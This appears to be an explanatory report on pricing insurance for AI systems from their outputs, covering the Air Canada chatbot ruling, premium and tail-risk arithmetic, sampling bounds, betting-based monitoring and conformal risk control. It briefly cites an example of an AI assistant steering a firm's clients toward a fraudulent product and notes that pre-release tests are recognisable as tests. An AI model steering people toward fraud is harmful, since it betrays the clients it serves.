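# Pricing and Insuring the Risk of AI Systems from Their Observable Outputs

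## Insurance, AI failures and what an outsider can observe

AI insurance covers losses that an artificial intelligence system causes, either to the business that runs it or to other people who then claim against that business. Some of these losses already fall under policies that firms hold for other reasons. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) list policies such as technology, cyber, professional, media and employment liability, and note that several commercial ventures in dedicated AI cover are under way.

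To sell a policy, an insurer has to estimate how likely a harm is and how large it will be, usually from experience with similar policyholders. Insurers have little such experience with AI so far, and AI systems are opaque. Lior (2022), in *Insuring AI*, expects the lack of experience to ease with time and treats opacity as the difficulty peculiar to AI. Lior argues that because nobody can evaluate how a system reaches a decision, its conduct is unforeseeable and accurate premiums are hard to calculate.

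Unexplained AI failures may still be foreseeable. Car insurers cannot inspect a driver's judgement, but they set premiums from what groups of drivers do. In a text on ratemaking, the Casualty Actuarial Society (2021) calls it a persistent misconception that actuaries assess an individual's propensity to suffer losses with great accuracy. Actuaries do not need that accuracy if they have a reasonably stable loss rate across many cases. An insurer or auditor who cannot inspect the inner workings of an AI model may still be able to find such a rate in its output evidence, meaning its answers, decisions, actions and their recorded results.

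### The Air Canada chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the reply, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two one-way flights between Vancouver and Toronto for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within the week. The airline refused. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel.

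In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled mostly in Moffatt's favour. A screenshot showed what the chatbot had written, the airline's webpage showed the real policy, and an airline representative had already admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words". The tribunal decided the case without information about what kind of system the chatbot was, which Air Canada did not provide. It rejected the argument that the airline could not be held liable for what its chatbot told customers, and it found that the airline had not taken reasonable care. It awarded damages of $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the $979.48 the trip would have cost at a bereavement fare of $380 each way plus taxes and charges. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

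Business Law Today points out that this is not a court decision, so its weight as precedent is limited. But the case does show that someone can establish a loss while knowing very little about the model. The screenshot gives the size of one loss, but to set a premium an insurer also needs the rate of such losses, which depends on how many other customers received the same answer and how many of them bought a ticket because of it. The tribunal had no reason to look into either number.

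### How an insurer builds a premium

In the simplest model of a short-term policy, described in the open actuarial textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), the policyholder pays a known premium at the start of the period and the insurer reimburses a random loss at the end. According to Werner and Modlin, the premium should cover the insurer's expected losses and expenses plus its target profit.

The expected loss per insured unit, which actuaries call the pure premium, is the number of claims per unit (frequency) times the average cost of a claim (severity). In a worked example in *Basic Ratemaking* (2016), losses of $18.75 million over 150,000 insured units give a pure premium of $125. Multiplying a frequency of 0.05 claims per unit by a severity of $2,500 per claim gives the same result.

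The loading is the amount the insurer adds to the pure premium, or expected payout, for uncertainty, capital, costs and profit. *When Indemnity Insurance Fails* (2025) writes the premium as (1 + θ) × (expected payout + γ), where γ is expenses that do not grow with losses and θ is the charge for bearing risk. With γ at $15 and θ at 0.25, a pure premium of $125 becomes a premium of $175, so the loading is $50. Actual loadings can be much higher. *When Indemnity Insurance Fails* cites a finding by Jung and Jung that the median ratio of expected loss to premium in US homeowner's insurance is about 28%. At that ratio, the premium for the same $125 would be about $446. Homeowner's insurance has this high a loading even though it is an old line with a great deal of data, so a high premium for AI cover would not by itself prove that the insurer is guessing.

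The arithmetic works because of pooling. The outcome of a single policy with a 5% chance of a $2,500 claim has a standard deviation of about $545, more than four times the pure premium. For the average of 10,000 such policies, the standard deviation is about $5.45, since it shrinks with the square root of the number of policies. This is why *Premium Foundations*, a chapter of the same open textbook, treats the premium equation as holding over a portfolio and not for one contract.

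This result depends on the policies being independent. If every pair of policies has a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the average never drops below about $54, however many policies the insurer sells. Many AI products share the same underlying models, and Tomei and colleagues list these shared components as an obstacle to assessing AI risk.

### An invented example: the refund agent

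Suppose a retailer runs an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools as well as writing text. The agent reads refund requests, looks up orders and issues payments. It handles 200,000 requests a year. A failure is a payment outside the retailer's written refund policy, and the average loss per failure is $150. These figures are fictional.

If p is the failure rate, the share of requests on which the agent fails, the expected yearly loss is 200,000 × p × $150, or $30 million × p. At a rate of 0.1%, that is 200 failures and a loss of $30,000. At 0.5%, it is 1,000 failures and a loss of $150,000. Everything except p is easy to find in the retailer's books.

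Suppose an insurer cannot tell a 0.1% agent from a 0.5% agent. It has one applicant of each kind and charges both the average expected loss of $90,000, before loading. The careful retailer won't pay three times its expected loss, so it leaves. The insurer now collects $90,000 from the careless one and expects to pay out $150,000. This is adverse selection, the tendency of worse risks to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them from better ones. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that adverse selection blocks meaningful cover for AI developers until third-party audits supply verified information.

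The pure premium, which is the expected payout, also depends on the contract's terms. The deductible is the loss that the policyholder bears first, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. *Robust Estimation of Loss Models for Truncated and Censored Severity Data* (2022) studies fire cover that pays the part of a loss above 7 million Norwegian kroner, up to a maximum payment of 28 million. The insurer pays nothing for a fire that costs 5 million, 13 million for one that costs 20 million, and 28 million for one that costs 50 million, which leaves the owner to cover the other 22 million. Two contracts on the same physical risk can therefore have different pure premiums, as *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026) observes.

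Deductibles lower the premium and, as *Asymptotic Analysis of Risk Premia Under Linear Risk Sharing* (2021) notes, give policyholders a reason to prevent damage. This counters moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once insured. A deductible also changes which risks the insurer covers. Suppose the retailer using the refund agent bears the first $50,000 of losses each year. If failures occur independently at a rate of 0.1% and cost exactly $150 each, the yearly total has a mean of $30,000 and a standard deviation of only about $2,100, so the insurer will practically never pay. Nearly all the risk the insurer takes on is that the true rate is higher than 0.1% or that failures arrive in batches.

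An average gives little information about years of that sort, so insurers also look at the tail. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 95% is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, note that it is also called mean excess loss, mean shortfall and tail VaR. If the retailer's year has 100 equally likely outcomes, with an average loss of $30,000, and the five worst cost $60,000, $80,000, $100,000, $160,000 and $600,000, the CVaR is the average of those five, $200,000. Value at risk marks only the point where the worst 5% begin, here $60,000. If the worst outcome cost $6 million instead, value at risk would stay the same, while CVaR would rise to $1.28 million. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, claim that reflecting dangers beyond the threshold is one of CVaR's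 merits.

Tail risk raises the premium because the insurer has to hold capital against it. If the insurer sets aside the $170,000 between the expected loss and the CVaR, and its investors want 10% a year on that money, it has to add $17,000 to the loading, which is more than half of expected claims. The loading also depends a good deal on how the insurer charges for the tail. In one setting that *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) models, the loading is 24% of expected payouts under one method and 188% under another. Nobody has observed the refund agent for 100 years, so the five worst years come from a model of its failures, and the CVaR is only as accurate as that model.

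### Levels of access

What an outsider can learn about p depends on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a system and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities from which a language model picks its next word. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its internal activity on a given input, and can train it further. Casper and colleagues classify training data, documentation and the developer's own test results separately, as outside-the-box access. Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access, which is the simpler usage.

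Most outside evaluators work with black-box access, which Casper and colleagues consider insufficient. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to a model from information about it and time to test it, and defines three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. Time can be the tightest constraint. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

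A trace, the ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls and actions during one task, fits this scheme awkwardly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classes traces as grey-box evidence, although they require no view of the model's weights. The firm that deploys the model typically holds them. In the paper's example, an AI assistant steers a financial firm's clients toward a fraudulent product, and an outside regulator who sees only the harmful outputs has to infer the cause with low confidence. An insurer is better placed than that regulator. Because the retailer wants cover, the insurer can require access to the traces as a condition of the policy, and it can count failures without knowing their cause.

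Even if the logs are complete, a year of clean records may come from a model that the retailer no longer runs, because the provider can update the model without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list reliably proving which version produced an output as an unsolved problem.

### What the outputs can show

The most familiar output evidence is a set of scored answers. Someone writes 2,000 refund requests with known correct decisions, runs the agent on them and marks the results. The marks yield error rates, and the kind of error matters. If the agent gets 40 requests wrong but 36 of those are refusals of valid refunds, the error rate is 2% and the rate of payments outside policy is 0.2%. An insurer that covers only such payments should use the smaller number. (Wrongful refusals can cost money too, so the wording of the policy had better settle which errors it covers.)

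Some systems also state how confident they are in each decision, and an outsider can compare that confidence with results. If a system marks 1,000 decisions as 95% certain, about 950 should be correct. If only 900 are, the system errs twice as often as its stated confidence implies, and an insurer that relied on that confidence would charge half of what it should.

In live operation, there is no list of correct decisions to compare the agent's against. A program can still check every payment for rule violations, such as a refund that exceeds the price or an item bought outside the return window. This gives a count of violations over all 200,000 requests instead of a sample. Traces also show the order of events. If the agent pays a refund before looking up the purchase date, the payment may comply with policy by luck. A list of payments would record a success, but the trace would show a habit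 of paying before checking, which will eventually cost money.

All these checks need a checkable property, which is a condition on an output that can be judged true or false under a stated rule. Examples are "the refund was within written policy" and "the chatbot's answer matches the bereavement page". A screenshot was enough to settle the second, but whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care was a matter of judgement that a tribunal had to decide. An agent can also lose money on payments that pass every check, for example if fraudsters find a gap in the written refund policy.

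A rule that checks individual outputs will miss some harms, because no single output is wrong. Brundage and colleagues use the term "emergent social phenomena" for risks that arise from interactions between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence or AI-induced psychosis. A thousand messages to a lonely user might each be unobjectionable. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can also satisfy simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning. Other harms may appear only after the policy has expired. For example, code that an AI system writes this year may pass its tests but let an intruder in three years from now. User complaints, which Brundage and colleagues list among an auditor's possible sources, reveal some of these harms, but only when users notice that something has gone wrong.

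The refund agent is a fair first test because it avoids most of these difficulties. With the payment records and the written refund policy, an outsider can count last year's failures and work out the cost of each. But the insurer sells cover for next year, when the model may be a new version and some customers will have learned how to talk it into improper refunds. Which facts about a system's outputs would justify a price for its future failures, and under what assumptions?

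## The case that a tested failure rate can support a premium

The strongest argument for pricing from outputs rests on random sampling. Suppose the insurer takes the retailer's 200,000 refund requests from last year, has a computer pick 3,000 at random, and pays reviewers to compare each decision with the written refund policy. They find 6 payments that the policy didn't allow, so the estimated failure rate is 0.2%. The insurer can also calculate how far above 0.2% the year's true rate could plausibly be. This calculation doesn't depend on how the agent makes its decisions, so it works the same way for a neural network, a list of rules or a human clerk. It also works if the failures came in batches, because the insurer chose the requests at random.

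### Bounding the failure rate

If a share p of requests fail and the insurer draws n of them independently, the number of failures X in the sample follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The insurer can put an upper bound on p with the exact 95% Clopper-Pearson bound. This is the failure rate U at which a sample of size n would contain k or fewer failures only 5% of the time. *RubricWorld* (2026), a paper on automated graders, writes U as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which a spreadsheet can compute. For 6 failures in 3,000, U is about 0.39%.

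*CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same bound to black-box control programs that learned by trial and error. It distinguishes the confidence level (here 95%), which reflects the chance that the sample is misleading, from the highest tolerable failure rate, which is a decision about how much risk to accept.

If none of the n requests in a sample fails, the formula simplifies. This happens with probability (1 − p)^n, and setting that equal to 0.05 gives U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, U is about 3/n. By this "rule of three", 3,000 requests without a failure support a failure rate below about 0.1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which audits a detector of AI-written text, gives the exact minimum for a 0.1% bound as 2,995 requests.

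If the insurer repeated the whole audit many times, the bound would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. The same paper warns that this does not make it 95% probable that this particular agent's rate is below 0.39%. Calculating that probability would also require an assumption about how common good and bad agents are.

The bound also depends on who runs the test, and how. Suppose the retailer does its own sampling and the true failure rate is 0.2%. A batch of 3,000 requests then has about a 6% chance of containing two failures or fewer. If the retailer runs ten batches and submits only the best, the chance that the submitted batch has two failures or fewer rises to about 47%. The test requests may also not be independent. If someone writes 3,000 requests by rewording 30 originals, the agent may get all the variants of one original wrong together, so the test provides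 much less information than 3,000 independent requests would. An insurer can avoid both problems by fixing the sample size in advance and drawing the requests from real records itself.

An agent that has not gone live has no records from which to draw test requests, so testers need requests that resemble what customers will send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most pre-release evaluations are unrepresentative and recognisable as tests.

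### Which figure to charge on

Expected yearly claims are $30 million times the failure rate p. The estimate of 0.2% gives $60,000, and the upper bound gives about $118,000. An insurer with many clients would normally base the premium on the $60,000 figure. Sample estimates err in both directions, so across a few hundred independently tested agents the errors largely cancel, and total claims are close to the sum of the estimates. If the insurer based every client's premium on the upper bound, it would collect about twice what it expected to pay out, and a competitor could undercut it.

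The insurer should account for the gap between the two figures in the loading. If it knew that the rate was exactly 0.2%, and failures were independent, the year's claims would vary by chance with a standard deviation of only about $3,000. The standard error from sampling just 3,000 requests is about $24,500, eight times as large. If the insurer holds capital for the $58,000 between the estimate and the upper figure, and its investors want a 10% annual return on that capital, the premium rises by $5,800.

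More testing narrows the gap between the estimate and the upper figure. A sample of 30,000 requests with 60 failures gives the same estimate but lowers the upper figure to about $74,000, which cuts the capital charge to $1,400. For a one-year policy, the extra 27,000 reviews would save $4,400, so they are worth buying only if each costs about 16 cents or less. A fairly crude test may be enough for a risk of this size.

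An insurer has reasons to charge more than the estimate. A sample without failures gives an estimate of zero, and no insurer will provide cover for free. The errors also stop cancelling if retailers know their own rates better than the insurer does, because those whose samples came out too high will decline the quote and leave the insurer with those whose samples came out too low. Actuaries reduce the first problem, and part of the second, by blending a client's results with those of similar clients, a method called credibility weighting. Suppose comparable agents fail on 0.3% of requests and the insurer counts that experience as 2,000 requests with 6 failures. A client with 6 failures in 3,000 then counts as 12 in 5,000, which is 0.24%, or $72,000 a year. A client with no failures in 3,000 counts as 6 in 5,000, and its premium is based on $36,000 a year.

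Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recommend something close to this. Their lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and the other authors include staff of insurers and AI developers. They propose a schematic formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

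The first three terms give the expected loss. The next two adjust for the system's safeguards and the industry that uses it, and the accumulation loading covers losses that hit many policyholders at once. With the adjustments set to 1 and a profit margin of 10%, the refund agent's premium is $60,000 / 0.9, or about $66,700. The formula has no term for error in the estimated probability, so an insurer that used it after a small test would have to add one.

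Trout and colleagues would estimate the probability term with performance evaluations, which test a particular system under the conditions it will face. They expect claims statistics to only partly replace these tests. Industry averages hide differences between systems built on the same model, and they soon go out of date because the technology changes quickly.

Tests can reveal such differences. In a sample of 3,000 requests, the 0.1% agent from the adverse-selection example should fail about 3 times and the 0.5% agent about 15. If the insurer treats any agent with eight or more failures as a bad risk, it will misjudge the better agent about 1% of the time and the worse one about 2%. At a few dollars per review, the test costs less than the $60,000 by which the insurer would otherwise undercharge the careless retailer.

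### When failures are rare

This works because a refund failure costs little and is fairly common. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. The refund agent would need 15 years to handle that many requests, and its provider would have replaced the model many times by then.

Whether such a low rate matters depends on what a failure costs. If an agent handles N requests a year and a failure costs s dollars, showing that this failure adds no more than L dollars to expected yearly claims takes about 3 × N × s / L trials in which it never occurs. For a $150 refund error, an L of $30,000 requires 3,000 trials. For a failure that costs $1 million, such as wiping a customer database, the same L requires 20 million trials, as many requests as this retailer handles in a century. The number of trials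 grows in proportion to the cost of the failure, so sampling is least useful for the losses that a buyer most wants to insure.

An agent may also fail in ways nobody has thought of. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure testers have not yet seen. The problem goes back to a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, and it resembles estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. They tried their method on a dataset of about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had sorted the failures into 538 kinds. They needed about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, which is a very weak assurance for an insurer.

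Li and colleagues acknowledge that if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited harm, no amount of sampling can bound the expected cost of failures that testers have not seen. A policy limit caps the insurer's share of that harm, but the policyholder and the public still bear the rest.

Their experiments also measured the effect of imperfect checking. An AI judge is cheaper than a human reviewer, but if it misses half of all failures, an agent with a 0.2% failure rate appears to have a 0.1% rate. One of their remedies is to send a random share of sessions to an accurate reviewer and use the differences between the reviewer's and the judge's verdicts to correct the judge's count. Certifying the same 10% level this way took 896 accurate reviews on average, compared with 3,045 without the AI judge, but the testers had to run 8,943 sessions.

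### Monitoring after the sale

The insurer will want to keep checking the failure rate once the policy is in force. It cannot just recalculate the binomial bound every week, because the bound is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, and if the insurer checks often enough, it will eventually see an alarming result by chance.

Statisticians have a method for this called testing by betting. Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, states its principle: a bettor who starts with one unit of capital and never risks more discredits a forecaster to the extent that the final capital is large. Here the forecast is the retailer's claim that the failure rate is at most p₀. An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and bets that the agent does worse. After each checked request,

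new wealth = old wealth × [1 + b × (x − p₀)]

where x is 1 if the agent failed and 0 if it did not. The number b sets the size of the bet and lies between 0 and 1/p₀, so that wealth never falls below zero.

If the true rate is p, the average multiplier is 1 + b × (p − p₀). This is no more than 1 when the claim is true, so the bettor cannot then expect to profit. Ville's inequality therefore limits false alarms. If the claim is true, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An insurer that accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm sets α at 0.05 and acts if the $1 becomes $20. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) use the same alarm rule to detect when an autonomous agent's surroundings no longer match the model behind its safety guarantees. They stress that the 5% covers the whole run, however long it lasts.

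Suppose the retailer claims a failure rate of 0.2% and the insurer sets b at 1.5. Each clean request multiplies the bettor's wealth by 0.997, and each failure multiplies it by 2.497. If the agent's failure rate has risen to 0.5% and it fails 5 times in the first 1,000 requests, the bettor's initial dollar grows to $4.88. After another 1,000 requests with 5 failures, it passes the $20 threshold and reaches about $23.90. The retailer handles about 550 requests a day, so the insurer knows within four days if it checks them all. If the claim were true and the agent failed only twice in the first 1,000 requests, the bettor would have 31 cents left.

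Small changes are much harder to detect. With b at 1.5, the bettor tends to lose money whenever the true rate is below about 0.33%, so a rise from 0.2% to 0.25% would probably never set off the alarm, although it adds $15,000 a year to expected claims. Even with the best b for that rise, detecting it would take around 50,000 requests. Nobody knows in advance which change to expect. Li and colleagues handle a similar problem by spreading the initial capital over many bet sizes.

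Reversing the bet gives an upper bound on the failure rate that stays valid whenever testing stops. To argue that a rate is below u, Li and colleagues multiply the bettor's money by 1 + b × (u − x) after each request, so it grows with each clean one. With b at 1 and u at 0.1%, the dollar reaches $20 after 2,998 clean requests, three more than the fixed-size test requires. But one failure at that setting loses 99.9% of the bettor's money, so in practice a tester would bet less and accept a longer test.

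Under Shafer's rules, a bettor who passes $20, keeps betting and falls back to $2 can report only the $2. An insurance contract should therefore set the threshold in advance and state that crossing it ends the bet and triggers a review. The rules also require anyone who makes several bets against related claims to report the combined result. If an insurer monitors 1,000 honest policyholders, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect up to 50 false alarms, so it should investigate an alarm before cancelling a policy.

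The method has already been used for similar problems. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) uses betting to test claims about how much of a set of accounts is misstated, and *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses it to detect changes in a language model's behaviour. An insurer could use either kind of test without asking the provider whether it had updated the model.

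### Conformal risk control

Sampling and betting measure a system as it is, while conformal risk control adjusts the system until its expected loss falls below a chosen level. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced the method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) for any system with a setting that makes it more cautious.

Suppose the refund agent attaches a confidence score to each payment, and any payment with a score below a threshold t goes to a member of staff, who applies the policy correctly. Raising t can only reduce the losses from automatic payments. The retailer takes n past requests with known correct decisions and calculates the loss Lᵢ(t) that each would have caused at every threshold. If no single loss can exceed B and the target is an expected loss of r per request, the rule is to choose the lowest t for which

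[L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ r

The next request's loss is not yet known, so it enters the sum at its worst possible value, B. If the n past requests and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new one is equally likely to be any member of the group. Its expected loss is therefore at most the group's average, which the rule has kept at or below r.

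If each failure counts as 1, the target is 0.1% and n is 3,000, the total allowance is 3,001 × 0.001, or about 3. The unknown request uses up 1, so the retailer raises t until at most 2 of the past requests would have been failures. The method also works in dollars. A target of 30 cents per request corresponds to $60,000 a year, and 3,001 requests give an allowance of about $900. If the largest possible refund is $1,000, the unknown request alone exceeds the allowance, and no threshold passes the test. The retailer would need at least 3,333 past requests, even if none of them caused a loss. The method requires a limit that no single loss can exceed, and a higher limit uses up more of the allowance.

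This is attractive to an insurer, which could make the threshold a condition of cover and calculate the pure premium from r without knowing why the agent fails. But the guarantee is an average over both the new request and the draw of past requests that set the threshold, so expected losses at this retailer's particular threshold could still exceed r. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, aiming to miss at most 10% of each polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If those results follow a bell curve, about 45% of the splits missed more than 10%, though some of the variation comes from the limited number of test images.

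An insurer with hundreds of separately calibrated clients gets close to the promised average failure rate. If it has one client, or hundreds who all use a product that the vendor calibrated once, its result depends on a single calibration and could be worse than that average. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes a stricter alternative, risk-controlling prediction sets, which keeps the expected loss below the target with high probability over the calibration data. With 3,000 past requests and a target rate of 0.1%, this method allows no failures at 95% confidence, while conformal risk control allows two.

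A retailer might prefer to control a different loss, the share of automatic payments that are wrong, but raising the threshold can increase that share. If 3 of 2,500 automatic payments are wrong and a higher threshold removes 500 correct ones, the share rises from 0.12% to 0.15%. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the original method can fail arbitrarily badly on such losses, and develops versions whose guarantees depend on how much the chosen setting moves when one data point changes.

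Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence, but it still fails if the customers change between calibration and use. *CARE* (2026) assumes exchangeability when it uses the method to limit hallucinations in medical summaries, so a hospital that began to treat different patients would need to calibrate again.

### Borrowing a professional's premium

All of these methods estimate how often a system fails, but a premium also depends on the average cost of a failure. In the refund example, that cost came from the retailer's books. For an AI system that drafts contracts or gives advice, there may be no such record. One proposal is to use claims data from human professionals instead. Flo and Rudolf, who spent a month exploring the idea of founding an AI insurance company and described it on the Effective Altruism Forum, wanted to begin with professional indemnity insurance for legal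 AI tools. This insurance pays when a professional's mistake harms a client. If reviewers found that an AI system and human lawyers made mistakes at the same rate, the insurer would assume that both were equally likely to cause a malpractice suit and would price the AI from the lawyers' claims history.

The idea is worth taking seriously because insurers trust claims history more than any other evidence, and AI has hardly any. It also avoids the need to estimate from scratch how often a bad clause leads to a lawsuit. Flo and Rudolf point out that the size of a legal loss depends almost entirely on the context of the case, and that its likelihood depends partly on whether the client sues. Much of that context carries over if an AI system does the same work for the same clients. Trout and colleagues similarly argue that the cost of human errors can be used to estimate the cost of AI errors,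 because a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal exposure as an employee who does.

To compare an AI system with lawyers, an insurer first has to establish that their error rates match. If lawyers make mistakes in 2% of contracts and an AI system makes mistakes in 20 of a sample of 1,000, the AI's estimated rate is also 2%, but its 95% upper bound is about 2.9%. The insurer also has to convert the premium to a price per contract, because a policy for one lawyer covers only the work that one person can do in a year. If a lawyer drafts 200 contracts a year and pays a $4,000 premium, the price is $20 per contract, so an AI system that drafts 20,000 contracts should cost $400,000 to insure.

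Even with the rates and volumes settled, mistakes that are equally frequent may not be equally severe. Suppose a lawyer and an AI system each make 10 mistakes in 1,000 contracts. Each of the lawyer's mistakes costs $5,000, for a total of $50,000. Nine of the AI's mistakes also cost $5,000 each, but in the tenth it invents a clause that costs the client $200,000, which brings its total to $245,000. Flo and Rudolf expect substantive legal errors to make up a larger share of claims against legal AI than of claims against lawyers, so the insurer would at least need to compare mistakes by type and use the matching part of the lawyers' claims history.

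Claims against firms that use the same AI system can be correlated, even if they are as frequent as claims against lawyers. If 1,000 lawyers each have a 1% chance of a claim and err independently, the insurer expects 10 claims a year with a standard deviation of about 3. If 1,000 firms use one AI system and a single flaw harms either all of their clients or none, a 1% chance of that flaw also gives an average of 10 claims, but the standard deviation is nearly 100. The pure premium is the same, but in a bad year the insurer has 1,000 claims to pay. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for more than 80% of the market for the models that businesses build on. An insurer can therefore use the lawyers' history for a first estimate of the average cost of a claim, but not of the capital it needs to hold.

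## Pricing a classifier from its error rates

One failure rate is enough for the refund agent because its policy covers only one kind of error. A binary classifier, which sorts cases into yes and no, makes two kinds, and they can differ greatly in cost. A classifier that reads mammograms (X-rays of the breast) makes a false positive when it flags a healthy woman's scan, which leads to a follow-up examination she did not need. It makes a false negative when it passes the scan of a woman with cancer, which can delay her treatment and lead to a malpractice claim.

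Most classifiers give each case a score, and whoever runs the system sets a decision threshold above which the score counts as a yes. Lowering the threshold of a cancer classifier makes it miss fewer cancers but flag more healthy women. The same model can therefore carry very different risks depending on its threshold, which anybody with access to the settings can change. In *Algorithmic Insurance*, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki propose that the insurer choose the threshold and write it into the policy.

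### From error rates to a distribution of losses

The calculation starts from two rates. Sensitivity is the share of actual cancers that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of healthy scans that it passes. If the classifier reads N scans a year and a share π of them show cancer, then on average

missed cancers = N × π × (1 − sensitivity)

needless follow-ups = N × (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

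Multiplying each count by its average cost and adding the results gives the expected loss. *Insuring Algorithmic Operations* (2026) builds its premium on this kind of calculation and then adds surcharges for capital and tail risk.

An average cost conceals how much the cost can vary. A missed tumour may cost little if the next scan catches it early, and a great deal if the patient dies and a jury awards damages. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki deal with this by using cost scenarios. In scenario s, where a missed cancer costs cₛ and a needless follow-up costs dₛ, the loss at threshold t is

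Lₛ(t) = missed cancers(t) × cₛ + needless follow-ups(t) × dₛ

Each scenario has a probability, so the error rates and the list of costs together give a distribution of losses at every threshold.

Suppose a vendor's classifier reads 10,000 scans a year, 50 of which show cancer, and the vendor is liable for both kinds of error. A needless follow-up always costs $500. A missed cancer costs $8,000 in an ordinary year (90% probability), $30,000 in a bad year (8%) and $150,000 in a severe year (2%). The cost might rise because a court ruling has raised damages in all such cases. The table compares two thresholds. Its figures are fictional, and the number of errors stays the same from year to year to keep the arithmetic simple.

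| | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 20 | 5 |
| Needless follow-ups | 10 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 99.7% | 96.0% |
| Loss in an ordinary year | $165,000 | $240,000 |
| Loss in a bad year | $605,000 | $350,000 |
| Loss in a severe year | $3,005,000 | $950,000 |
| Expected loss | $257,000 | $263,000 |
| CVaR at 95% | $1,565,000 | $590,000 |

The 50% threshold is more accurate, costs slightly less on average and is cheaper in nine years out of ten. But its CVaR, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, is 165% higher.

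### Why the most accurate threshold can have a worse tail

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki look for the threshold with the lowest CVaR. Following Rockafellar and Uryasev, one can write the CVaR at threshold t as

CVaR(t) = minimum over η of { η + E[max(L(t) − η, 0)] / 0.05 }

where η is a trial amount of money and E[…] is the average amount by which the year's loss exceeds it. At the 50% threshold, the minimum is at an η of $605,000. Only a severe year exceeds that amount, by $2.4 million, and since severe years have a probability of 2%, the average excess is $48,000. Dividing by 0.05 gives $960,000, and adding η gives the $1,565,000 in the table.

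Accuracy counts every error once, whatever it costs. If a scan's score q is its true probability of showing cancer, then flagging it carries an expected cost of (1 − q) × d and passing it carries an expected cost of q × c. The classifier should flag the scan when q is greater than

d / (c + d)

If both errors cost the same, this is 50%, which is why 50% is the most accurate threshold for such a score. In the example, a missed cancer costs $12,600 on average over all years, so the threshold that minimises expected loss is 500 / 13,100, or about 3.8%. The worst 5% of cases consist of the severe years and some of the bad ones. A missed cancer in these cases costs $78,000 on average, so the threshold that minimises CVaR is about 0.6%.

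An insurer concerned about extreme losses will sometimes want a higher threshold rather than a lower one, because the error with the extreme cost may be a false positive. For example, a bank's fraud detector might wrongly freeze a company's accounts on payday. *Cutoff Threshold Decisions for Classification Algorithms with Risk Aversion* derives how the best threshold relates to the costs and to the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, for both risk-neutral and risk-averse decision-makers.

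An insurer does not need to find the exact threshold that minimizes CVaR. If CVaR changes smoothly with the threshold, then near the minimum it rises roughly with the square of the distance from the best threshold. A small error therefore raises CVaR very little, but an error ten times as large raises it about a hundred times as much, as long as the approximation holds.

### The contract

Under the proposed contract, the vendor has to run the classifier at a threshold set by the insurer. In return, the insurer pays for losses from the classifier's errors, up to one limit per claim and another for all claims in the period. The premium has two parts:

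Premium = (1 + θ) × expected payouts + capital charge

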